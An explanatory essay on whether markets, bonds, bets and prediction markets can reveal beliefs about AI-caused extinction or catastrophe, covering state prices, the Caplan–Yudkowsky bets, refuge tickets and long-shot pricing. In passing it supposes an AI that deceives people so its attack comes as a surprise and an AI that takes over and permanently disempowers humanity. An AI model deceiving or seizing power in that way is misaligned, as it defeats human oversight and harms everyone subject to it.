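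*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) multiplies the value of a future dollar by 1 as long as asset holdings still matter to people and by 0 afterwards. The state price of extinction is therefore zero, whether its probability $\pi$ is 1% or 99%. A trader may still care about extinction more than about anything else. The price is zero because a dollar paid after extinction would help neither her nor her children.

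Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* gives a related reason for the lack of such contracts: there is little point in buying protection from people who will not be around to pay. Setting the money aside beforehand, as catastrophe bonds do, would not help, because the money would still be worthless after extinction.

### Two traders who disagree

Suppose one trader puts the chance of human extinction by the end of 2030 at 1% and another puts it at 30%. Suppose also that both value a dollar at the end of 2030 at 95 cents today if they are alive to spend it.

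| Contract, paying at the end of 2030 | Value to the 1% trader | Value to the 30% trader |
|---|---|---|
| $1 if humanity is extinct | 0 | 0 |
| $1 if humanity is not extinct | 94 cents | 66.5 cents |
| $1 in any case (a plain bond) | 94 cents | 66.5 cents |

Neither trader will pay anything for the first contract. Each would exchange the second for the bond one for one, because the two pay differently only in a future where the dollar is useless. So they have no reason to trade either extinction contract against the bond, even though their estimates differ by a factor of thirty. Each contract's price relative to the bond would be the same if the traders swapped estimates.

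An extinction contract could still have a price. Many exchanges create contracts in pairs, one "yes" and one "no", and collect a dollar for each pair. If the exchange pays no interest on that dollar while bonds pay 4% a year, a buyer of "no" will offer at most 85.5 cents for a dollar in four years. Someone else would have to pay the other 14.5 cents for the "yes", and would do so for a reason other than money, such as the wish to send a warning. The price would reflect the interest rate on bonds rather than a 14.5% chance of extinction. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi list no extinction contracts largely because everyone would want to buy "no".

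The two traders do disagree about the bond, which the pessimist values 27.5 cents lower than the optimist does. She would gladly sell it to the optimist, which amounts to borrowing money she thinks she may never have to repay. Bets that pay the pessimist in advance rely on this difference.

### Why the chance of extinction cancels

Andrews and Farboodi prove the general result behind the example. Let $M$ be the value today of a dollar in a given future, before allowing for how likely that future is. In the notation above, $M$ is $q/\pi$. The price $V(Y)$ of an asset that pays an uncertain amount $Y$ on some date is the probability-weighted average of $M \times Y$ over all possible futures, written $E[MY]$.

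Now divide the futures into those where money still has value ($M > 0$) and those where it has none ($M = 0$), and let $e$ be the total chance of the latter. They add nothing to the average, so

$$V(Y) = (1 - e)\; E[\,MY \mid M > 0\,]$$

where the bar means "given that". A second asset with payment $Y'$ on the same date has the same factor $(1 - e)$ in its price. Dividing one price by the other removes it:

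$$\frac{V(Y)}{V(Y')} = \frac{E[\,MY \mid M > 0\,]}{E[\,MY' \mid M > 0\,]}$$

The ratio depends only on what people believe about futures in which money is worth having. Suppose a share will be worth $150 in a boom or $50 in a slump, and the two are equally likely if humanity survives. Let $M$ be 0.8 in the boom and 1.2 in the slump. With no risk of extinction, the share costs $90 and a bond that pays $1 costs $1. With a 30% risk, the share costs $63 and the bond 70 cents, so the share is still worth ninety bonds.

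This holds only for payments on the same date. The price ratio between a bond due in 2030 and one due in 2040 does depend on the chance of extinction in between. News about extinction can also arrive with other news. An alarming new AI system might raise both the danger and the profits that chip makers would earn if people survive. Their shares would then rise relative to bonds because of the profits.

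The same arithmetic slightly distorts ordinary prediction markets. The LessWrong post imagines a contract that pays $1 if a die shows 4, 5 or 6, with the bet cancelled if it shows 1. The chance of winning is 50%, but a trader should pay up to 60 cents, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. In general, the break-even price of an event $E$ when extinction $X$ would cancel the bet is

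$$P(E \mid \text{no } X) = P(E)\,\frac{1 - P(X \mid E)}{1 - P(X)}$$

so traders should overpay for events that make extinction less likely and underpay for those that make it more likely. The post derives this by treating extinction as a refund of the stake, which its author concedes makes no sense. If prices are measured in bonds with the same due date, no refund is needed, as long as a dollar is worth the same to survivors whether or not $E$ happens.

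The distortion is small over short periods. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, which would have delayed advanced AI by cutting off the supply of chips. If the chance of extinction that year were 3%, falling to 0.2% after an invasion, a contract on the invasion otherwise worth 9 cents would be worth about 9.3 cents. A market that settles before the danger arrives is not distorted this way, because the loser will still be alive to pay.

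### What the price of a bond still contains

The factor $(1 - e)$ cancels in a ratio but remains in each price. The optimist in the example would lend money until the end of 2030 at about 1.5% a year, while the pessimist would want about 10.7%. If most people shared her fears, they would save less and interest rates would rise. When $\delta$ is the chance each year that money loses all value, and $r$ is the interest rate that would prevail without that danger, the rate $y$ satisfies

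$$1 + y = \frac{1 + r}{1 - \delta}$$

If $r$ is 2%, an annual extinction risk of 1% raises the rate to about 3%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on the older observation that people have reason to discount the future because they will die, and that a risk of extinction leads to the same formula. A trader without heirs has the same reason to want a higher rate whether she expects only her own death or everyone's.

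An interest rate alone cannot show whether people fear extinction, because many other beliefs have the same effect on it. The pessimist would also want 10.7% if she thought extinction impossible but expected her spending to grow about 4.6 percentage points a year faster, again with risk aversion of 2. She would want the same rate if she thought there was a 30% chance of a future so abundant that an extra dollar would be worthless. Andrews and Farboodi's model treats that future and extinction identically, because $M$ is zero in both.

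Extinction risk lowers the price of a safe bond, but the risk of a survivable disaster raises it. Barro (2006) argued in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* that the possibility of events like the world wars and the Great Depression helps explain why safe interest rates are so low. People will pay a lot for an asset that still pays when they are poor. If a disaster would halve spending and so quadruple the value of a dollar, a one-point rise in its probability raises the bond price by the same amount that a three-point rise in extinction risk lowers it. If an AI scare led investors to raise their estimates of both risks in that proportion, the bond price would not change.

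This affects attempts to estimate the odds of catastrophe from economic data. *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study that fitted a model of sudden losses of capital to American data from 1947 to 2008, including the average real risk-free interest rate. The fitted losses occur about every 1.4 years and average only 4%. These results are evidence about shocks that people survive. Any fear of extinction would have raised the interest rate, and a model without extinction has to attribute that rise to something else.

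### Survivors, slow declines and takeovers

The proof assumes that nobody is left who wants money, so it doesn't cover a catastrophe with a few survivors. The price of a contract on such a catastrophe would still be nearly impossible to interpret, because it would depend more on guesses about life afterwards than on the chance of the catastrophe. If one person in ten thousand survives, a trader has to multiply the value of a dollar paid afterwards by 1/10,000, her chance of being among the survivors. With a risk aversion of 2, if survivors live on a hundredth of today's spending and a dollar still buys what it does now, each dollar is worth ten thousand times as much to her, which cancels out her small chance of surviving. If survivors live on a tenth of today's spending, the contract is worth a hundredth as much, and if dollars no longer buy anything, it is worth nothing.

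Such guesses vary by location. A commenter on the LessWrong post was tempted to bet on nuclear war, since he lives in Australia and thinks its government is more likely than most to keep functioning. He hesitated because the exchanges pay in US dollars.

Partial collapse also weakens the rule that danger raises interest rates. When a bank becomes more likely to default, its value can rise on paper because its debts are less likely to be paid. *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation* (2020) compares this with the argument that extinction risk justifies caring less about the future. It objects that default happens piecemeal and that the survivors must cover what the others owed, which can lower the appropriate discount rate, even below zero.

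Markets would keep working through most of a slow extinction. If people stopped having children, banks and courts could operate for decades, and contracts on annual births would pay out in money people could still spend. Only a contract on extinction itself would be worthless. How much we could learn from markets about an AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on how long it takes, since one that was over in a day would leave no time to settle any contracts.

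Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive. *The Paradox of Doom* gives the example of an AI that takes over and permanently deprives people of power. People might still want money, so in principle they could insure themselves against this. In Chen's model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' portion of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Their stocks pay off when households need the money. With a 1% chance of the event, the price of these stocks relative to their dividends is about twice that of other stocks.

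The gap narrows when part of that 1% becomes a chance of extinction in the model, because the losses that households wanted to insure against become less likely among the futures where anyone survives. AI agents wrote this part of the paper, and Chen reports that a different proposition in it is incorrect as written, so the figures are best taken as an illustration.

Insurance of this kind works only if whoever is in charge after an AI takeover respects share ownership. Hindustan Times points out that the AIs would be the winners of a takeover, which would make them the natural sellers of insurance against it. Prices can carry information about a takeover only if it would leave property rights intact. Traders leave a takeover that abolishes those rights out of their calculations, as they do extinction, even if eight billion people would survive it.

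### Peter Thiel's thought experiment

The technology investor Peter Thiel considered the same problem in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay published by the Hoover Institution in 2008. He observed that investors who prepare for the apocalypse miss great opportunities if it doesn't come and end up with nothing if it does. It therefore seems rational for a mutual fund manager to ignore thermonuclear war, since there would be no mutual funds after it.

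Thiel imagined a company whose shares will be worth $100 if the world economy integrates peacefully. In his example, that has a one in ten chance of happening, and the alternative is "too terrible to consider". In theory a share should cost $10, but it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive. Thiel asked whether it would make sense to pay any price up to $100.

The price-ratio result helps answer him. If the terrible future would wipe out every asset, a bond that promises $100 is also worth only $10 today (leaving out ordinary interest). The share and the bond are then worth the same, but neither justifies giving up more than $10 of spending now. Someone deciding how much to save should take the apocalypse into account, but once she has decided, she can ignore it when choosing between investments.

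Thiel also suggested that extreme valuations, such as those of internet shares in 1999, might indirectly measure how few ways there are to reach a good future, because investors who see no future elsewhere will pay almost anything for their one chance. This seems wrong for extinction. A person who fears extinction can still spend her money beforehand, so the fear should lower the prices of all long-lived assets. Investors in 1999 might have paid more for internet companies because they thought older companies were doomed, but that is a belief about which shares would pay off if the world continued.

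He is more convincing about the sellers of protection. Companies that insure against global catastrophe keep much of the premium in any world where investors survive, whether or not they judged the risk correctly. He sets out the cases in a footnote. In a quiet year, the insurers keep all of it. After an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, they recover their losses by charging higher premiums. After something much worse, such as a surprise nuclear bomb, a government bailout or the cancellation of policies would probably limit their losses. Only a catastrophe that destroyed markets and governments would ruin them, and then there might be nobody left to claim on the policies.

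### Questions that can only settle "no"

The insurers' good record points to a second problem, which would remain even if people traded honestly on extinction. Somebody must be alive to settle a question such as "Will humanity be extinct by 2030?" Every extinction question settled so far has therefore settled "no", and would have done so however great the danger had been.

Suppose the true chance of extinction were 5% every year. Humanity would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years. If it survived, a forecaster who had said 0% each year would have a perfect record, and one who had correctly said 5% would have a worse one. If it did not, nobody would be left to compare them, whereas people survive a fifty-year flood and can see which traders ignored the risk. Forecasters also can't pool many cases of extinction, as they can with hundreds of dams. Thiel makes this point about his own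 figure of one in ten, which nobody can measure directly because the world has only one history.

Philosophers disagree about whether our survival so far is evidence that the risks have been low. In 2010 a group including Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record hides some dangers, because no one could have observed a past in which humanity had died out. According to the LessWrong post, betting is distorted whichever side is right, because traders never have to pay if they are dead.

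Using play money doesn't solve the problem. On the website Manifold, people trade with a currency that has no cash value, so many of them presumably trade for reputation or for fun. But a good reputation would be as worthless as money after extinction, because nobody would be left to award it. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* has shown Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, but nobody could ever check these figures against an outcome. The post *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* defends play money by citing the site's good calibration, which means that events it prices at 70% happen about 70% of the time. That evidence comes from questions that people could settle, so it doesn't carry over to a question that people can settle only one way, by humanity surviving.

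Some users have tried to design around the problem. One Manifold question asks traders to predict how experts at the end of this century will describe the chance humanity had of surviving, on a scale where evidence of survival adds one to a running count. Those experts will know that humanity survived, so the question subtracts one from their answer. This corrects for the fact of survival, but not for what the experts will have learned about why people survived, for example that AI proved easy to control. They could not have learned that in a world where AI killed everyone.

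In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong user complains that people cite the bond market as proof that AI will not kill anyone soon, when they could have markets on that question. The user offers play-money markets on deaths from AI, designed to suffer much less from selection than questions about extinction.

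## Bets and prediction markets that settle before the catastrophe

A contract that pays out after extinction is worthless, so people who want to bet on extinction have to arrange an earlier payment. The simplest way is for the optimist to pay first.

### The optimist pays first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Under the terms Caplan published, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 unless AI has ended the world by then. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if the world does end. Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control, although he probably couldn't collect in that case.

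Nobody else took up the offer for nine years, until Greg Colburn did in April 2026. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030.

The terms imply a break-even chance of extinction. Let $A$ be the payment now, $B$ the repayment, $T$ the years between them and $r$ the real interest rate (the rate after expected inflation) that the two would use if there were no danger. The bet is fair when the chance of the end is

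$$e^* = 1 - \frac{A}{B}\,(1+r)^T$$

With $250 now, $500 after about 3.7 years and a real interest rate of 2%, the break-even probability is 46%. For the 2017 bet, which runs for thirteen years, it is about 35%.

The bet doesn't show that Colburn puts the chance of extinction above 46%. Repaying double in 3.7 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the first bet, asked how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. If Colburn can borrow $250 from a bank for less than 21%, the bank is offering him the same bet on better terms. The bet doesn't show what Caplan thinks the chance is either. Bonds and the bet are equally worthless to him if the world ends, and the bet pays far more if it doesn't, so he should prefer the bet whatever he thinks about extinction, provided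 he trusts Colburn to pay. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which his $100 would have doubled anyway.

Heavy borrowing would be better evidence of a belief in doom than accepting a prepaid bet. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks people who took the view seriously obviously would. *The curve of AI death*, a LessWrong post, replies that such borrowing would be unwise even for someone who expects the end soon. It cites the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. Under that rule, nobody stakes everything on an uncertain outcome. Someone who borrows heavily and gives humanity an even chance of surviving the decade has the same chance of still being alive and in debt when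 it ends.

The possibility of default makes the figure even less certain. If Caplan thinks there is a 20% chance that Colburn won't pay even though the world survives, his break-even chance of extinction falls from 46% to about 33%. One commenter on the 2017 bet thought that whether both men or their heirs would remember and bother to settle in 2030 mattered more than interest rates or the end of the world. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how firmly he believed his own thesis. Collateral would normally solve this, but the pessimist has to be able to spend the money before the end, so it can't sit in escrow. He could pledge a house, since he can live in it in the meantime, which would make the bet a mortgage.

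The stakes are also tiny. A hundred dollars over thirteen years is almost nothing to a professional writer, so he might accept the bet for reasons that have little to do with the odds. Yudkowsky said he wanted to have Caplan's luck on the side of human survival, since he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

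Another commenter described an older bet with Yudkowsky that avoids some of these problems. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world survives it. The bet pays out only if people are still alive, and it is about what such an AI would do rather than about interest rates. But it will never settle if nobody builds such an AI.

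### A place in the shelter

The economist Robin Hanson looked for an asset that would stay valuable as close to the catastrophe as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposed selling places in a shelter. The shelter might be hidden in a mine and always house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Its operators would auction tickets for the amateur places years ahead, each valid for a stated period, and people could trade them afterwards. If a disaster struck during that period, the people inside would be more likely to survive.

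The price of such a ticket would also move with interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. Hanson's later version, in Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, addresses this by pairing each shelter with an adjacent resort that is just as plain but offers little protection. Most of the other influences affect both tickets about equally, so Hanson's indicator is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. He priced a shelter at $2 million for 36 people with four years of supplies, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

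Suppose a stay is worth $R$ to the buyer in normal times, a protected place during a disaster is worth $W$, and the chance of a disaster in that period is $p$. The ratio of the two prices is then roughly

$$1 + \frac{pW}{R}$$

If $R$ is $500 and $W$ is $500,000, a refuge ticket costs twice as much as a resort ticket when $p$ is 0.1%. If buyers would pay $5 million for a place during a disaster, the same ratio implies that $p$ is only 0.01%. The level of the ratio is therefore hard to interpret, but changes in it are easier, because the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles when $p$ doubles, as long as $W$ and $R$ stay the same.

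Hanson was most interested in conditional tickets. A ticket might be valid only if the United States and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations, or only if governments had begun a particular geoengineering programme. If refuge tickets valid only with the programme were cheaper, relative to resort tickets, than those valid only without it, he would infer that traders expect the programme to make disaster less likely. That inference could be wrong, because governments might begin geoengineering only if the climate had become much worse, and then tickets that require the programme would be expensive even if it helped.

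A commenter objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a real emergency. Hanson replied that a ticket has value if it gives a substantial chance of getting in, and that comparisons between policies are distorted only if the policy itself changes that chance. He also conceded that ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so somebody would have to subsidise the shelters for the sake of the information and the lives they might save.

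Ticket prices would reflect only the disasters that a shelter helps people survive, such as an engineered pandemic, which residents could wait out behind sealed doors. If a hostile AI took permanent control of the surface, the residents could never safely leave, so traders would pay no more for a ticket however likely they thought such a takeover was.

### Selling when others become afraid

Someone who worries before other people do can profit from a shelter ticket without ever using it, by buying early and selling once the others are frightened. Tyler Cowen's advice to buy put options applies the same idea to ordinary shares.

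Cowen had already defended it in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). People worried about AI had told him at a conference in Berkeley that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would be good at deception. He replied that if share prices will not fall even partly in advance, then neither events nor further argument will persuade any more investors, so the worriers are in effect predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He asked why anyone should hold a view today that twenty more years of evidence will not make more convincing to others.

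This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects both a growing movement and a calm market, but new converts lower share prices only if their belief gives them a reason to sell. An investor who becomes convinced that AI will suddenly kill everyone in 2035 has no reason to hold bonds instead of shares, because she expects both to become worthless on the same day. If she also expects AI to make companies much richer first, she should buy shares. Yglesias knows committed safety advocates who recommend call options on index funds, which pay off if the whole market rises fast. He writes that, for an investor, the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble.

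The blog Strange Loop Canon began by largely agreeing with Cowen. Investors make money when they hold an unpopular view that others later adopt, so a person who refuses to bet on doom must think that nobody else will come to expect it in time. But someone who sells shares short can lose everything in a long boom before the crash that proves her right. The blog imagines a bank creating an "AI Collapse Linked Note" for people with a few million dollars to spend. By the end it has changed position and argues that someone who cannot say what will happen, or when, has very little to bet on.

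Put options avoid that kind of ruin because the buyer can lose only what she pays. Whether they are a good bet depends on her beliefs. Suppose $5,000 of options a year would pay $100,000 in a crash, and ordinary causes produce a crash that large about once in thirty years. Ordinary crashes then return an average of 67 cents per dollar spent, and the sellers keep the rest as a reward for taking the risk. If a buyer sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and thinks half of such catastrophes would crash the market first, her estimate of the yearly chance of a crash rises by about one percentage point, and her expected return rises to 88 cents. She would still lose money on average, though insurance can be worth buying at a loss. If she put the chance of catastrophe at 80%, each dollar would return about $1.66 on average.

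On these figures, Cowen's challenge is strong against people who think catastrophe is very likely and expect some warning. It is much weaker against the larger group who worry about a one-in-five or one-in-twenty chance. Cowen anticipates one of their excuses, that markets price distant and unusual risks badly. He replies in Marginal Revolution that the options should then be cheap, which gives these people even more reason to buy.

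A reply in Hindustan Times in September 2026 accepted that Cowen's call for accountability was understandable but argued that the bets are hard to place. Fear of AI-assisted hacking had already helped double the share price of the security company CrowdStrike in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings. A buyer at that price profits only if hacking turns out even worse than other investors expect. The article also suggests a more adventurous strategy, which it calls untested, of buying credit-default swaps on regional banks. These contracts pay if a bank fails to repay its debts, and the theory is that smaller companies are more exposed to hacking and fraud. But a bank can also default because of bad property loans, and an AI-designed pathogen might kill a great many people before any particular bank missed a payment.

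### Near misses and other precursors

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong granted that Hanson's tickets might work and that markets might survive some catastrophes, but he worried about how traders would learn from their mistakes. Someone who overestimates the danger and bets on it loses money steadily and eventually has to stop, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe happens. Even then, the second trader loses only if ticket holders get into the shelters and fare better than those outside. Since people are often irrational about such dangers, Armstrong wanted a market that would correct both mistakes.

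He suggested betting on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or the number of accidents in biotechnology. These events are survivable and they recur, so bettors who underestimate the risk lose money as regularly as those who overestimate it. Each is a precursor event, an observable event that makes a later catastrophe more likely and that people can bet on and collect on before the catastrophe happens.

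Precursor markets meet nearly all of the five conditions. Their weakness is that the catastrophe itself still lies one step beyond what they measure:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{precursor}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{precursor}) + P(\text{catastrophe without the precursor})$$

If traders put the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 20%, and one such accident in fifty would run out of control, the chance of catastrophe from such an accident is 0.4%. If only one in five thousand would, it is 0.004%. Trading can improve the 20% estimate, but it helps little with the fraction of accidents that would run out of control, which people would have to estimate from engineering or from a long series of accidents that ended well. The market also doesn't cover a catastrophe that arrives without warning, which is what Cowen's opponents in Berkeley expected.

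*The curve of AI death* uses a series of play-money contracts on Manifold, each about a larger number of deaths caused by AI. Its author notes that the sizes of plagues, wars and financial disasters tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by about the same factor. If AI disasters followed one too, the prices of contracts on smaller death tolls would suggest the probability of the largest. Some people expect a more abrupt pattern, in which AI kills a few people in car accidents and then, a few years later, kills everyone at once. The author thinks their arguments are too speculative to justify moving so far from the usual curve.

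Even if the power law holds, small differences in price can greatly change the extrapolated estimate. Suppose contracts on at least 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths trade at 20, 8 and 3.2 cents, so that each tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance by 2.5. Continuing at that rate to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about one in 7,000. If each tenfold increase divides the chance by 3 instead, the prices are 20, 6.7 and 2.2 cents, and the chance is about one in 30,000. Differences of about one cent in the second and third prices therefore change the estimate for extinction by a factor of four.

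The contracts also need rules about what counts. One reader asked whether a contract would count a case in which a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that escaped and killed more than ten million people. The author had not decided, but he was more inclined to count it if the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the pathogen was, and less inclined if someone could point to an obvious human blunder. Contracts on accidents inside AI companies have a further difficulty, because they can settle only on what the companies disclose or investigators uncover.

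*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting now on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Such a bet can settle next year even if the event is decades away. But a trader wins by predicting the later price, even if that price is wrong because the later bettors are ignorant.

### How locked-up money protects a wrong price

A contract on a precursor may take years to settle, and the money behind it usually has to stay with the exchange until then. On Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, a dollar backs each pair of "yes" and "no" contracts, and a trader can withdraw it only by returning both contracts or waiting for the outcome.

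Suppose informed traders all know that an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years. A safe bond pays 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest. A dollar in five years is then worth 82.2 cents today. A "yes" contract, which pays a dollar if the event happens, is worth 1% of that, so an informed trader buys it only below 0.8 cents. A "no" contract is worth 99% of it, or 81.4 cents, so she buys that only when "yes" costs more than 18.6 cents. At any price between 0.8 and 18.6 cents, she does better to buy the bond. If "yes" trades at 15 cents, the price is fifteen times the true probability, yet betting against it would earn an average of only about 3.1% a year, less than the bond pays.

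In general, with a true chance $p$, a safe return $r$ and $T$ years to wait, informed traders who care only about the average outcome will leave alone any "yes" price $y$ in the range

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^T} \;\le\; y \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

The width of the range does not depend on $p$. It is about 18 cents for five years, which hardly matters for an event with an even chance but is far larger than the fair price of a bet on a rare one. For a rare event, most of the range also lies above the true chance. If well-funded, informed traders are present, a five-year price of 1 cent is good evidence that the chance is no higher than about 1.2%, because they would have bought otherwise. But a price of 15 cents is compatible with any chance from zero to about 18%. Locking up money is therefore a problem mostly because it lets prices stay too high.

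Interest on open positions greatly narrows the range. The table shows the "yes" prices that could persist when the true chance is 1% and bonds pay 4%.

| Years to settlement | No interest on positions | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 4.8 cents | 1.0 to 1.5 cents |
| 5 | 0.8 to 18.6 cents | 1.0 to 3.4 cents |
| 10 | 0.7 to 33.1 cents | 1.0 to 5.7 cents |

Kalshi, the other large exchange, pays the 3.5% shown in the table on cash and open positions. Only customers in the United States and its territories with an average monthly balance of at least $250 are eligible. The rate can change at any time, and it was 4.05% when Kalshi announced interest on positions in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. A trader planning to hold a position for ten years would have to guess what the rate will be over that period.

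Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026, its published list had thirteen entries, including the 2028 presidential election, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. None concerned AI. The company said the payments were meant to keep long-term prices accurate, so it evidently recognises the problem. A long-dated contract on an AI accident would still have that problem unless Polymarket added the contract to the list.

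*The curve of AI death* notes that even in Manifold's play-money markets, traders who are sure humanity will survive have little reason to buy "no" on extinction, because they can earn a better annual return in the site's other markets.

### What long shots have cost

The range shows which prices can persist, but not which ones occur. Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones, a pattern economists first documented at racetracks and call the favourite–longshot bias. A contract on a rare disaster is a long shot, so if the same bias applies, its price will exaggerate the danger.

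Prices on Kalshi have greatly overstated the chances of unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected more than 300,000 prices from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, which means that these contracts won less than half as often as their prices implied. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. There is some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025. Apart from the least-traded fifth of contracts, heavier trading did not make prices more accurate.

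Long shots stay overpriced partly because betting against them earns little. If a 5-cent contract wins only 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, but someone betting against it must put up 95 cents to earn about 2% on average, before fees. The delay in payment cannot be the main cause, because Bürgi and colleagues used only prices from the last ten days before a market closed. They can reproduce the pattern by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances. They also cite a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of an earlier exchange, InTrade, where long shots were overpriced well before closing but not significantly so near the end, as one would expect if the delay in payment caused the error.

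The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until it settled. For purchases below 10 cents, their answer depends on how they add up the results.

| Method | Average return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
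|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% |

An "event" on Polymarket is a heading, such as a presidential election, that may include a separate contract for each candidate. Buyers of long shots came out slightly ahead in the typical event, but they did worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money. They also did well in sports. In politics they lost 16% when every contract is weighted equally and 46% when every dollar is. In technology they lost about 21% and 19% by the same two measures, though the second figure is too uncertain to rule out a small gain.

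These percentages can make the prices look less accurate than they are. With all purchases pooled, cheap contracts paid out only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Together with the loss of 19.35%, this implies an average price of about 1.2 cents and an average chance of winning of just under 1%. The prices were therefore excellent forecasts for most purposes. Small errors matter more for a catastrophe, where the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.5% chance may determine how much to spend on prevention.

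Polymarket also offers a partial test of the locked-money explanation. When exactly one of three candidates will win, a trader who creates and sells a "yes" contract on each normally needs three dollars of collateral, but in some events one dollar can back all three. If scarce collateral kept long shots overpriced, losses on them should be smaller in those events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe instead estimated larger losses where traders could share collateral. They caution that they compared different events, not the same events before and after a change. Most contracts in their data also ran for far less than five years. None of these results comes from a contract on a rare disaster several years away, because no contract opened on either exchange could have run for five years and settled within the periods studied.

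### Who would pay to be right

Half of the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied attracted less than $8,982 from both sides combined. Even a trader who won all of it would not recover the cost of a serious investigation into an AI system. The busiest tenth of contracts attracted more than half a million dollars on average, but a market of typical size can reward only people who already have the relevant knowledge for some other reason.

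Even a better forecast doesn't guarantee a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes, which the market prices at 10, 89 and 1 cents. A forecaster puts the chances at 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Her forecast is poor, but by a standard measure of accuracy it beats the market's. If she bets on the outcome she thinks most underpriced, the first, she pays 10 cents for something worth 5. She would have made money on average by spreading her bets, buying or selling each contract in proportion to the gap between her estimate and its price. Gu and colleagues (one of whom works for Kalshi) prove that, for this measure of accuracy, this strategy has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market, provided that she can trade without moving the price much, which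 she couldn't do in a thinly traded contract on AI accidents.

A sponsor who wants the information can pay for it. In Hanson's design, an automatic market maker stands ready to trade at a price that moves with each purchase, and the sponsor covers its losses. A trader who moves the price from $p_0$ to her own estimate $q$ has an expected profit, if she is right, of

$$b\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{p_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\,\right]$$

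where $b$ is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. Take the dam engineer from the first section, who puts the chance of failure at 10% when the market says 2%. The expression in brackets is about 0.084. If her inspection cost $50,000, the sponsor would have to set $b$ at about $590,000 to make it worth her while, and could lose up to $2.3 million if the dam failed, but only about $12,000 if it held. For a public body worried about a serious accident, this might be a reasonable price, though the body would then be paying for research through a market when it could also hire the engineer.

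### Which contracts exist, and what the law allows

Very little money is traded on AI catastrophe. Manifold has many questions about it, but they use play money, and *The curve of AI death* says the extinction questions trade more like opinion polls than markets. On Polymarket, the whole technology category, which covers much besides AI, accounted for about $260 million in purchases over more than three years, or 1.1% of the money spent, compared with 37% for sports.

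Contracts on how governments will respond to AI are easier to settle than contracts on disaster. In July 2026, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, suggested that prediction markets could be offering a hint of a slowdown in AI development. Even an accurate price for a slowdown would be an ambiguous guide to the danger. The price could rise because traders had learned of something alarming, or because voters had become more cautious, in which case the danger might be falling.

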